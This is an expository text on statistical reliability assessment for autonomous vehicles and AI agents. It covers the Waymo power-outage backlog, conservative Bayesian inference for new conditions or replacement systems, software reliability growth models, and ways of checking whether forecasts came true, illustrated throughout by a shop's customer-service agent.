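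Conditions can be new even when every task is familiar. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had cars on the streets at the time.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. During a larger one on a Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer and added to the congestion, and Waymo eventually suspended the service.

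At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the cars had coped with the early stages of the power cut, but the requests had overloaded the system as the outage continued into the evening. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars that entered the affected area. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and at least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes.

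Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A log of individual crossings would probably have given little warning of it. The cars had already encountered dark signals, so further encounters would have added nothing to a Good-Turing estimate, and each further crossing in a small power cut would have improved the statistical bound. The unfamiliar condition was the number of cars that needed help at once. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, so one car's wait depends on how many others need help.

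A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, and that clearing them may be hard for a system that treats each car as independent. The usual reliability formulas make the same assumption about tasks. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that a manager told the hearing Waymo has since changed its system so that it can notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut. According to the manager, the cars can then cross dark junctions without asking.

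The shop's agent has a similar dependence if it passes difficult cases to staff. Two employees who take five minutes over each case can handle 24 an hour. If the payment provider breaks down and the agent hands over 60 cases in an hour, 36 customers will still be waiting when the hour ends, and the last will wait another hour and a half. The shop should therefore look up the largest number of hand-overs in any one hour of its log, and test what happens above that number before giving the agent more work.

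## Using a belief that the new conditions are no worse

Sometimes an owner has reason to think the new conditions are no harder than the old ones, but isn't certain. Suppose the shop wants to use its agent on a second website, which sells the same kinds of goods at lower prices and gets fewer refund requests.

Conservative Bayesian inference can treat the agent's 3,000 earlier successes as some evidence of its reliability at the new site. The assessor first states a belief that the new conditions are no worse, such as 95% confidence that the agent is no more likely to fail at the new site than at the old one. The method then calculates the lowest confidence in the agent's reliability that is consistent with this belief, a few others and the record. It wouldn't help with the plan for large refunds, because the shop has no reason to believe that a mix with fifty times as many large refunds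 is no riskier.

### Replacing a full prior with a few beliefs

The choice of prior would hardly matter if the data contained many failures, but when there are none it can decide the answer, as it did in the shop's forecasts. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that an assessor who picks a complete distribution for mathematical convenience adds assumptions that no evidence supports, and can get a dangerously optimistic result without noticing.

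They start instead from a statement that an assessor might be able to defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0001". Here 0.0001 is the engineering target, ε, that the developers tried to reach, and 90% is the confidence, θ, that they reached it. For a vehicle, that confidence might come from verifying a simple safety subsystem and from the share of similar systems that later proved sound. It has to come from evidence other than the operating history, or the assessor would count the same tasks twice.

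Infinitely many priors are consistent with this statement. They differ in how they spread the 90% probability below 0.0001 and the remaining 10% above it. The method finds the prior that gives the lowest confidence in the claim the assessor wants to make, for example that the failure probability is at most b = 0.001.

For a record without failures, the worst prior has just two points. It puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.0001, because an agent that only just meets the target is less likely to produce a clean record than a better one. It puts the other 10% just above 0.001, because an agent there violates the claim but has the best chance of going undetected. After n successes, the worst-case confidence is

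θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Reaching 95% confidence takes about 830 tasks without a failure. It would take about 3,270 if the assessor had started with 50% confidence in the target, and about 5,710 with 10%. For autonomous vehicles, Zhao and colleagues set a target a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in that target needs 69 million fatality-free miles to claim that the vehicles are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million.

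After a failure, the conservative method can require much more testing than a uniform prior does. To support a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one fatality, it requires 3.88 billion miles, even with 90% confidence in the target, compared with 1.15 billion for a uniform prior. No amount of testing can support a bound below the target, because the worst prior puts no probability there.

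### City A and City B

Zhao and colleagues consider a company whose vehicle has a clean record in City A and is moving to City B. The assessor states a target, a confidence θ that the vehicle meets it in City A, and a confidence φ that the vehicle is no more likely to cause a death in City B than in City A. The death rate has a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since even perfect software can't prevent every tyre or engine failure. The assessor states no direct belief about whether the vehicle meets the target in City B.

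A prior now has to cover pairs of failure probabilities, one for each city. The researchers proved that the worst prior has three points:

| Possibility | Failure probability in A | Failure probability in B | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle only just meets the target in both | ε | ε | φ + θ − 1 |
| It just misses the required bound in both | b | b | 1 − θ |
| It is nearly perfect in A but just misses the bound in B | the floor | b | 1 − φ |

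If φ + θ is 1 or less, the worst-case confidence is zero however good the record is. Otherwise, after N successes in the old conditions and n in the new, it is X/(X + Y + Z), where

X = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(N + n)

Y = (1 − θ)(1 − b)^(N + n)

Z = (1 − φ)(1 − b)^n

This omits a factor for the floor, which is almost exactly 1 here. The successes in City A are evidence against the second possibility but not the third, because a nearly perfect vehicle would also have produced them. Only driving in City B can provide evidence against the third.

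Suppose the vehicle has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in City A, enough for 95% confidence there. If the assessor is certain that City B is no worse, the vehicle needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the vehicle needs about 19 million fatality-free miles in City B. At 80%, it needs around 170 million by the researchers' reading of their graph, or 177 million by their formula.

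The last figure is more than twice what the vehicle needed in City A, so a company might prefer to discard the old record and start again. Zhao and colleagues say that discarding knowledge may be unwise, although comparing results with and without it can be informative. They also point out that City A's 69 million miles depended on 90% confidence in the target. For City B, the assessor has only the weaker belief that conditions are probably no worse. So starting again would require 69 million miles only if the company could justify the same 90% confidence for City B directly.

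The same formula gives these results for the shop's second website, assuming 90% confidence that the agent meets a target of 0.0001 at the old site:

| Confidence that the new site is no worse | Worst-case confidence in a bound of 0.001, before any new tasks | New failure-free tasks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 0 |
| 99% | 98% | 0 |
| 95% | 92% | 560 |
| 90% | 85% | 1,350 |
| 80% | 72% | 2,240 |

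The shop could start by giving the agent a small number of the new tasks. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose this kind of gradual expansion for autonomous vehicles in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*.

The results also depend on the shop's 90% confidence in the target, which would be hard to justify for an agent built on a language model. If that confidence were only 50%, the 92% in the third row would fall to 82%.

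### When a longer record lowers confidence

If we are 80% confident that City B is no worse than City A, more driving in City A at first reduces the miles needed in City B. The number needed falls to a minimum of about 161 million after 358 million miles in City A, then rises to about 258 million after 10 billion. Zhao and colleagues call this a "too good to be true" case. At 99% confidence, the vehicle needs no miles in City B if it has driven between about 93 million and 14 billion miles in City A, but it needs some again if it has driven more than that.

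The shop's worst-case confidence would start to fall much sooner. If the shop is 90% confident that the new site is no worse than the old one, its worst-case confidence would peak at 85% after about 2,200 failure-free tasks at the old site, then fall to 75% after 10,000 and 28% after 30,000.

The cause is the third possibility in the table of City A and City B. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has only about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure, while a nearly perfect agent would almost certainly do so. A very long clean record therefore suggests that the agent is nearly perfect at the old site. Under the worst prior, every agent that is nearly perfect at the old site fails slightly more often at the new one than the bound allows.

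Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, expect readers to object to such a belief because experience would not normally support it, but they note that none of the assessor's stated beliefs rules it out. They advise an assessor who gets an absurd worst case to look for evidence the stated beliefs left out, or for a mistake in stating them. They also warn that the absurd prior may be the limit of a series of plausible ones, so the assessor can't reject it just because the result is unwelcome.

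Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the effect with a stronger belief. The assessor has to be φ confident that the new situation is no worse whatever the true failure probability was in the old one. They call this unconditional improvement. With this belief, as the old record grows, the worst-case confidence approaches

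φ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

This is the formula for a single setting with φ in place of θ. If the shop were 80% confident that the agent meets the target at each site and 90% confident in unconditional improvement, a long enough old record would reduce the new tasks needed from about 1,730 to 830. With no new tasks, confidence can't exceed φ. The theorem covers only the limit of a very long record, so the shop's 3,000 tasks might reduce the number by less.

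The belief is easiest to defend when someone adds a safeguard to an existing system. If the shop adds a rule that blocks any refund larger than the original payment, the agent should fail only on tasks it failed on before, however many those were. The second website is a weaker case, because the shop has no evidence that refunds are harder for the agent than other tasks.

### How much old evidence can replace new evidence

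In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference to their example of a city with fewer adverse scenarios in summer than in winter. They assumed 80% confidence for each season that the vehicle fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. The claim was that the vehicle fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000.

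With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, they report a worst-case confidence of 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. They estimate that these winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the limit depends on the stated beliefs as well as the length of the record.

These percentages may be too high. The researchers omit their proof, and the formula that Salako and colleagues published in 2021 for the same beliefs gives about 81% after one winter scenario and 85% after 1,000. The researchers' graphs stop at 1,000 scenarios, but under the 2021 formula, confidence would peak at about 2,200 and then fall.

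Old evidence can replace much more new testing when the assessor has stronger beliefs. In one of Salako and colleagues' vehicle examples, the assessor has 90% confidence in the target in both cities and 95% confidence that City B is no worse. The most useful record in City A is then about 460 million miles. By their formula, that record reduces the miles needed in City B from 75 million to about 17 million.

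### Replacing one system with another

The same reasoning applies when the system changes but the conditions don't. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops it for cases such as a nuclear plant that installs a supposedly better protection system. The paper calculates the worst-case average failure probability instead of a level of confidence.

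In one example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's worst-case average probability of failure is 0.11, because these beliefs allow an 11% chance that it fails on every demand. Ten successful tests lower the average to 0.005, and 1,000 lower it to 0.00104. It never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor has stated no belief that either system is better than that.

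An assessor can lower this limit by justifying some confidence that the old system was much better, or even fault-free. With 50% confidence that it was fault-free, 10,000 successful tests lower the worst-case average to about 0.00004. This wouldn't help with an agent built on a language model, which is unlikely to be fault-free.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the assessor's full set of beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one. This prior is optimistic once tests begin, even though it seems cautious when the new system is certainly no worse. In the worst case, if the old system was poor, the new one is only enough better to have a good chance of passing the tests. For an old system with an average failure probability of about 0.001, this prior gives the new one an average of 0.00008 after 10,000 successes, compared with 0.00014 in the worst case. After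 100,000 successes, the average from this prior is about a third of the worst-case figure.

### Where the no-worse-than figure comes from

Salako and colleagues list several kinds of evidence for a no-worse-than belief. Developers may have fixed known faults, used a better development process or added an independent safeguard. The old conditions may have been deliberately harder, as in a stress test. In each case, the doubt 1 − φ should reflect how often similar changes have made things worse. A change can improve one part of a system and weaken another. For example, Zhao and colleagues expect better driving software to make human safety drivers less able to step in when needed.

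Turning such evidence into a number is the weakest step. In 2020, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case of anyone stating a no-worse-than belief as a number. For bug fixes, they suggested 50% as a cautious value, since programmers improve software more often than they harm it. That would leave the shop with a worst-case confidence of 37%. In the winter and summer example, the drop in adverse scenarios doesn't show why the figure should be 90% rather than 80% or 99%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave a more formal link between the drop and the figure to future work.

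The shop can instead work backwards from its decision to the figure it needs. To use the agent at the new site at 95% confidence without collecting any more tasks there, it would have to be about 97% sure that the site is no worse. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure from history alone would take about 100 similar moves, none of which made an agent less reliable. A single shop is unlikely to have such a history, and it would also need many tasks from each move to tell whether reliability had fallen. Collecting a few hundred tasks at the new site would probably be easier.

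Some engineers reject the whole approach. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, Chambers (2025) argues that changing one line of code or one parameter of a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. His example is the internet company Cloudflare, where one faulty firewall rule caused a global outage in July 2019. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) makes the milder objection that even small changes to a system can alter its behaviour enough that earlier knowledge no longer represents it.

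Salako and colleagues accept that a small change can radically reduce reliability, but they consider this rare and think the old evidence is still relevant. Their method allows for such a change through 1 − φ. Using it seems better than discarding the record after every update, provided the assessor has a sound basis for φ. Littlewood and colleagues cite Ariane 5 as a warning, because its engineers wrongly believed that the new rocket would be no harder on a reused component.

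An assessor who can defend several ways of stating a belief may also be tempted to choose the one that requires the least testing. Salako and colleagues call this "unethical and dangerous" and say the choice must depend only on the prior evidence.

### What the worst case leaves out

"Conservative" here means using the worst result from any prior that fits the stated beliefs. This gives no protection if those beliefs are wrong. An owner who is 99% sure for bad reasons will get a high worst-case confidence and may skip tests that would have exposed a problem.

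The worst prior also depends on the claim, so Salako and Muhammad call the method's conservatism relative, not absolute. Suppose an assessor with 90% confidence in a target of 0.0001 sees 100 successes. The worst prior for the claim "at most 0.001" gives an average failure probability of about 0.0002. A different prior gives the true worst-case average, which is about 0.0005. Someone who reused the first prior to forecast the number of failures would underestimate the worst case by more than half.

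Like the 3/n rule, the calculations in this section assume that outcomes are independent and that the failure check is correct. If the shop's check caught only half of all failures at both sites, an owner with 95% confidence that the new site is no worse would need about 1,400 new tasks with no recorded failures, instead of 560.

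## Projecting a trend of improvement with reliability growth models

The calculations so far assume that nobody is repairing the agent. If developers fix the cause of each failure, the agent should become more reliable, and its average failure rate over the whole record will overstate its current rate. A reliability growth model is a statistical model that projects future failures from the trend in past failures as developers remove faults.

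These models need failure data, so the shop can't use one on its 3,000 failure-free tasks. Suppose another shop launched a less reliable agent 100 days ago. The agent handles 100 tasks a day and has failed 86 times, and the developers fixed the cause each time. It failed 33 times in the first 20 days but only 7 times in the last 20. The average is 0.86 failures a day, but the recent rate is about 0.35 and seems to be falling. The owner wants to know what the rate will be in a few months.

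### Equal faults and perfect fixes

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest software reliability models in 1972. In their model, a program starts with N faults, and each causes failures at the same rate φ. After every failure, programmers remove the responsible fault immediately and without adding a new one. The failure rate before the i-th failure is then

φ(N − i + 1)

If a program has 100 faults and each causes an average of 0.02 failures a day, the program starts at 2 failures a day, and each repair lowers that rate by 0.02. After 86 repairs, 14 faults remain, so the failure rate is 0.28 a day and the average wait for the next failure is 3.6 days.

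In practice, nobody knows N or φ, so analysts choose the values that make the observed gaps between failures most probable. Abdel-Ghaly (1986) explains in *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models* that this gives a finite N only if the gaps tend to lengthen. Otherwise the best fit is an infinite number of faults, which means the repairs have made no difference.

A finite estimate can still be very unstable. In Lyu's sample record of 24 failures over 70.7 hours, the model estimates about 370 faults when fitted to the first 16 failures, about 50 when fitted to the first 20, and 29 when fitted to all 24. Lyu notes that estimates are sometimes almost equal to the number of failures already seen, which makes the program look nearly finished.

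Goel and Okumoto's 1979 model treats the total number of failures as random instead of fixed. The expected number by time t is

a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the number of failures the analyst would expect in unlimited time, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure. The failure rate at time t is b times the expected number of remaining faults:

ab e^(−bt)

Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, notes that the two models are mathematically equivalent except in what the total means. Suppose the second shop's data give a = 100 and b = 0.02 a day. After 100 days, e^(−bt) is e^(−2), or 0.135. The model gives about 86 failures so far, about 14 still to come, and a current rate of 100 × 0.02 × 0.135, or 0.27 failures a day. It forecasts about six failures in the next 30 days, compared with 26 if the past average continued.

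The summary box in the online text of the National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015), a chapter of a US National Academies report on defence systems, mistakenly leaves out the minus sign in the formula's exponent. With the numbers above, that version gives −639 failures after 100 days.

In this model the number of faults is finite, so the program can reach a point where none are left. By day 300 the expected number of remaining faults is 0.25, so the model gives a 78% chance that the agent will never fail again, which is hard to believe of an agent built on a language model.

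### Faults of different sizes

Both models treat every fault as equally likely to cause a failure. Edward Adams's IBM study is strong evidence against this, because about a third of the faults each surfaced only about once in 5,000 years of use. A supplier still hears about such faults, because each one surfaces about twice a year across 10,000 machines running the program continuously.

Adams could measure these rates because IBM charged customers by machine use and so knew how much they used the software. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, notes that most published fault data include no measure of use. Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive fixes came from a few frequent faults found early in a product's life. For most faults found later, the typical user did better to wait for a failure before installing the fix, because fixes can cause new problems.

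Frequent faults tend to show themselves first, so the remaining faults become rarer on average as debugging goes on. Abdel-Ghaly describes a model by Littlewood that includes this effect. Suppose a program starts with 100 faults that vary widely in rate but average 0.02 failures a day, as in the example above. For one common choice of distribution, the average rate of a fault that is still hidden after t days is

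1/(50 + t)

After 100 days, that average has fallen from 0.02 to 0.0067. There are 33 faults left instead of 14, but together they cause only 0.22 failures a day. But by day 300, the program with unequal faults still fails 0.04 times a day, about eight times as often as the program with equal faults.

### Uncertain fixes

Littlewood and Verrall's model, published in 1973, also allows for repairs that make a program worse. Each repair produces a new version, and the model draws that version's failure rate at random from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. The chance that the version after i − 1 repairs runs for a time t without failure is

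(ψ(i)/(ψ(i) + t))^α

The analyst estimates α and the function ψ(i) from the gaps between failures. If ψ(i) rises with i, the gaps tend to lengthen. If it falls, the program is getting worse.

For example, suppose α is 2 and a repair raises ψ from 10 days to 11. The average gap between failures also rises from 10 days to 11, but the new version still has a 46% chance of failing more often than the old one. The developers can be fairly confident that a long series of such repairs will improve reliability, but not that any particular repair will.

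Under this model, the estimated failure rate also falls while no failures occur. At t days after a repair, the rate is α/(ψ(i) + t), so it drops from 0.18 a day just after the repair to 0.09 after 11 days without a failure. In the Jelinski-Moranda model, the rate stays constant until someone removes another fault.

### A power law

Another model does without faults altogether. In 1964 Duane observed that the total number of failures of hardware systems under development roughly followed a power of time, and Crow later turned this into a statistical model. The expected number of failures by time t is

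k tᶜ

and the failure rate is kc tᶜ⁻¹. The system is improving if c is less than 1 and getting worse if c is greater than 1. Abdel-Ghaly mentions two minor oddities: in an improving system, the rate is infinite at the start and approaches zero in the very long run.

With c = 0.5 and k = 8.6, the power law also gives 86 failures after 100 days:

| Day | Goel-Okumoto: failures so far | Goel-Okumoto: failures per day | Power law: failures so far | Power law: failures per day |
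|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 39 | 1.2 | 43 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 63 | 0.74 | 61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 86 | 0.27 | 86 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 98 | 0.037 | 122 | 0.30 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.0007 | 172 | 0.22 |

The totals are similar up to day 100, so the second shop might struggle to tell from its data which curve is right. By day 400 the forecast failure rates differ by a factor of about 300. Most of that difference comes from whether the faults eventually run out, which the shop can't observe on day 100. When Abdel-Ghaly compared a range of models on real failure data, none was accurate in every case.

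A power law with c = 0.5 implies that halving the failure rate takes four times as much use. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar pattern from tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total test time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They saw such diminishing returns consistently in their own work, and they attribute them, as described above, to testers finding the frequent faults first.

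### How the operational profile affects the parameters

Every parameter in these formulas depends on the operational profile, although none of the formulas contains a term for it. Lyu explains that each fault has a fail set, the inputs on which it causes a failure. How often the fault causes failures depends on the size of that set and on how often users supply the inputs in it. The rate φ or b therefore depends on how people use the software as well as on the software itself.

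Suppose one of the second shop's 14 remaining faults makes the agent mishandle one in ten large refunds, and large refunds are 0.2% of its 100 daily tasks. The fault then causes 100 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.02 failures a day, which is the value of b in the example. If large refunds rise to 10.2% of tasks, this fault alone will cause about one failure a day, nearly four times the model's forecast for all the remaining faults.

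The totals N and a also depend on the profile, because they count only the faults that current use can reach. If the agent has never received a warranty claim, a fault in how it handles such claims has a rate of zero and isn't among the 100. Likewise, ψ(i) and c describe how quickly repairs have reduced failures on the tasks customers have brought. A new task class has its own faults, which the developers have had no chance to find.

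Measuring time in days also makes the results depend on how heavily the agent is used. If the shop's traffic doubles in December, each fault will cause twice as many failures a day even though the agent is no worse. In 1975 Musa proposed measuring time by how long the processor spends running the program, and Lyu reports substantial evidence that this works better than calendar time. For an agent, the natural unit is the task. At 100 tasks a day, b is 0.0002 per task, and the current failure rate of 0.27 a day is a failure probability of 0.0027 per task.

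Lyu lists similar use during testing and operation among the standard assumptions of reliability growth models, but analysts don't always check it. Shape of Code's *deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) reviewed published models and found that discussions of whether tests correspond to customers' use are rare. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could yet use a growth model fitted in one environment to predict reliability in another.

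How often a fault causes failures can depend heavily on the inputs a program receives. Bishop, in *Estimating PLC logic program reliability*, studied an industrial program that controlled a mechanical device through motors and position sensors, and that had contained six known faults. One of the faults caused a failure in about one test in 7,000 when every input was equally likely to be on or off, but in two tests out of five when inputs were chosen so that changing one would often change an output. The second method of choosing inputs exposed all six faults within 486 tests, while the first had exposed only four after 10,000.

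### A worst-case bound

An owner who doesn't trust any of these curves can use a bound that holds for any mixture of fault sizes. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived the limit that Bishop later rescaled for new patterns of use:

expected failure probability ≤ N/(eT)

As before, N is the number of faults at the start and T is the number of tasks since then. The most harmful fault is one that causes a failure once in T tasks on average, and it has a 37% chance of having stayed hidden so far.

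If the second shop's agent started with 100 faults, the bound after 10,000 tasks is

100/(2.718 × 10,000) = 0.0037

The Goel-Okumoto forecast of 0.0027 is below this bound. The power law forecast of 0.0043 is above it, which is possible because that model sets no limit on the number of faults. The agent would need to run about 36,800 tasks in total, or 368 days, to bring the bound down to 0.001. The Goel-Okumoto model forecasts that the agent will reach 0.001 by day 150.

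The bound is usually pessimistic. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that it is about four times too high if the faults' failure rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude. But it is an average, so an unlucky program can exceed it. After T tasks, a fault that causes one failure every T tasks on average has either been removed or is still causing failures at its full rate.

The bound assumes that developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. If they need three failures to find the cause, the bound is three times as high, or 0.011 for the second shop. When a bad fix introduces a new fault, T for that fault starts at the date of the fix. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that one bad fix makes little difference in the long run, because the new fault gets its own long period of use, but this doesn't help much if an owner has to decide the week after the fix.

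A change of profile can matter far more. In Bishop's industrial example, going from uniformly random inputs in testing to inputs that exercise all the program's outputs about equally in use would multiply the bound by as much as 3,775, on a pessimistic view of where the faults were. Going the other way would multiply it by 1.3 at most, because testing would already have exercised all the outputs about equally. The second shop could apply this by testing every task class heavily before widening the agent's scope, instead of relying on customers to bring the rare ones.

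The hardest part is estimating N. For ordinary software, engineers can base the estimate on the program's length or the share of its code that tests have covered. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, acknowledge that such estimates are hard to verify and that the bound is invalid if more than N faults are found. For the first shop's clean record of 3,000 tasks, assuming a single fault would give an average failure probability of at most 0.00012, about a third of the figure from a uniform prior. But the shop has no basis for assuming a single fault or any other number.

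### Faults and fixes in an agent

Some of an agent's faults are ordinary software bugs. If the tool that looks up orders reads dates in the wrong format, a programmer can correct the code, and that failure will not recur. Reliability growth models apply to this part of the agent about as well as they do to other software.

A fault in the agent's written instructions is less clear-cut. If they give an out-of-date warranty period, correcting the number is close to a perfect fix. But suppose the agent is sometimes too generous with angry customers, and the developers add a sentence telling it to be firm. The agent may still be too generous, though less often. It will also process the new sentence during every other task, and might start refusing refunds that customers are owed. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound assumes that removing one fault leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged, and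 this edit could change many of them.

Retraining goes further, because it changes weights that the model uses for every request. The developers may be trying to correct one kind of mistake, but they can't say that they have removed one fault and left the other 13 in place. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists regressions caused by model updates among the failures that older classifications capture poorly. If the supplier replaces the model, the earlier gaps between failures come from a different agent, and there is no reason to expect the new one to continue the trend.

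It can also be hard to tell whether a fix worked. The National Research Council describes software failures as deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result, but many agents vary from one attempt to the next. If a request fails one time in ten, a single retry has a 90% chance of succeeding even if the developers changed nothing. They would need 29 successful retries in a row to reject a failure probability of one in ten at 95% confidence.

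Counting faults also takes some judgement. Three wrong refunds might be one fault, "misreads the returns policy", or three, one each for gift cards, sale items and late returns. The choice affects the number of faults found so far and therefore the estimate of how many remain.

Small departures from perfect fixing can have a large effect on the forecast. Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, gives a version of the Jelinski-Moranda formula for imperfect repairs:

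φ(N − p(i − 1))

The formula makes sense only if p is the chance that a repair works. If nine repairs in ten work, the second shop's failure rate after 86 repairs is 0.45 a day instead of 0.28. This calculation still assumes that a failed repair does no harm. The National Research Council considers growth models of limited use for predicting the reliability of software in development, mainly because repairs sometimes introduce new defects.

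Littlewood and Verrall's model probably fits an agent best, since it treats each change as a new version that may be better or worse and doesn't require a count of the remaining faults. It still needs a steady mix of tasks and a long series of similar changes. Fifty small edits to the agent's instructions might form such a series, but not if the agent was retrained partway through.

The developers can check for regressions by rerunning the 86 failed requests several times each after every change, along with a sample of tasks that used to succeed. Passing these tests would show that known mistakes had not returned. But this is debug testing, so it would not show how often the agent fails in use.

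## Checking whether growth-model forecasts came true

The Goel-Okumoto model and the power law both match the second shop's 86 failures but give very different forecasts, so a close match to past data doesn't show which forecast to trust. An analyst can nearly always improve the match by adding parameters to the curve, but this may not improve the forecasts.

The shop can test the forecasts on its own log. It fits each model to the first 30 failures, forecasts how long the agent will run before the 31st, and compares the forecast with the actual time. It then adds the 31st failure to the data and forecasts the 32nd, and so on. By the 86th failure, it has 56 forecasts from each model, all made using only the data available at the time.

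### Measures of forecast accuracy

The simplest measure is the relative error in the number of failures:

(forecast − actual)/actual

If a model forecasts 12 failures for next month and 8 occur, the relative error is 50%. This error has no upper limit for overestimates but can't be worse than −100% for underestimates, so an average of relative errors penalises overestimates more heavily. Underestimating failures is usually the more serious mistake for an owner deciding how far to trust an agent.

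Growth models also give a probability for every possible wait until the next failure, and a graph called a u-plot tests whether those probabilities are right. After each failure, the analyst looks up the probability that the model had given to a wait no longer than the actual one. If the model puts the failure rate at 0.27 a day, this probability for a wait of t days is

u = 1 − e^(−0.27t)

A failure after one day gives a u of 0.24, and one after five days gives 0.74. If the forecasts are right, the u values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth below 0.1 and half below 0.5. The u-plot shows the share of values at or below each level, so it should lie close to the diagonal. Too many small values mean failures came sooner than forecast, so the model is too optimistic.

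Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a u-plot. A model that was too optimistic in spring and too pessimistic in autumn might still produce an even spread of values. Analysts can detect this with a y-plot, which keeps the values in the order they occurred.

To compare two models, analysts use the prequential likelihood. For each model, they multiply together the probability densities it had given to the waits that actually occurred. Suppose the Goel-Okumoto model puts the second shop's failure rate at 0.27 a day and the power law puts it at 0.43. If the next failure comes after five days, the two densities are

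0.27 e^(−1.35) = 0.070 and 0.43 e^(−2.15) = 0.050

The ratio is 1.4 in favour of Goel-Okumoto. If another failure follows a day later, the ratio for that wait is 0.74, and the running product of the ratios falls to 1.03, which leaves the models almost level after two failures. If Goel-Okumoto were right and both rates stayed constant, the product would typically take about 24 failures, or three months, to reach 20 to 1.

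### Comparisons on real failure data

Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986) pointed out in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* that different models can give very different answers about the same program. They compared ten models by five methods, and different methods favoured different models. They proposed that users choose a model for each program by checking how well each model has forecast that program's failures so far. In *Software reliability prediction*, Brocklehurst (1995) reported that there was still no single model that gave accurate forecasts for every data set.

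Keiller and Miller (1991), in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, tried choosing models in this way on failure data from 20 programs. They fitted six growth models after 10% of each program's recorded running time, again after 20%, and so on up to 90%. Each time, they forecast the number of failures in the remaining time. They also tested eight rules for switching between the models, some based on fit and others on the accuracy of past forecasts.

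The table gives the average size of the relative error, ignoring its sign, for three of the models and two of the switching rules:

| Method | After 10% of the time | After 60% | After 90% | Average over all nine points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 166% | 106% | 70% | 122% |
| Exponential (Goel-Okumoto) | 103% | 66% | 47% | 71% |
| Logarithmic (Musa-Okumoto) | 91% | 57% | 40% | 65% |
| Whichever model fits best so far | 113% | 94% | 79% | 93% |
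| Whichever model has forecast best so far | 148% | 64% | 107% | 88% |

The last row uses the prequential likelihood to choose a model. The logarithmic model, in which failures keep getting rarer but never stop, did best overall, but its forecasts for the last tenth of the running time were wrong by an average of 40%. Some of its earlier errors were much larger. After 40% of one program's running time, it forecast about 20 further failures, and there were 3. After 10% of another's, it forecast about 38, and there were 154.

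None of the eight switching rules beat the logarithmic model. Keiller and Miller took this as a sign that none of the six models was a truly better description of the programs. A simulation by Sofer and Miller, which generated failures from known curves, supports that reading. One simulated program followed an exponential curve and was expected to have about 1.5 failures in the forecast period. The average forecast was 1.5 from the exponential model, 5.6 from the power law, and 1.9 from choosing the best-fitting of three models each time. Choosing by fit worked fairly well there because the true curve was one of the candidates, but on real programs it did worse than using the logarithmic model throughout.

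Keiller and Miller still thought the forecasts were accurate enough to help plan the maintenance of software with low or moderate reliability, but they ruled out using them for safety-critical software. They noted that nobody had proved that statistical fitting was better than drawing a curve by eye. The second shop should therefore include a simple forecast in its comparison, such as the average of the last ten waits.

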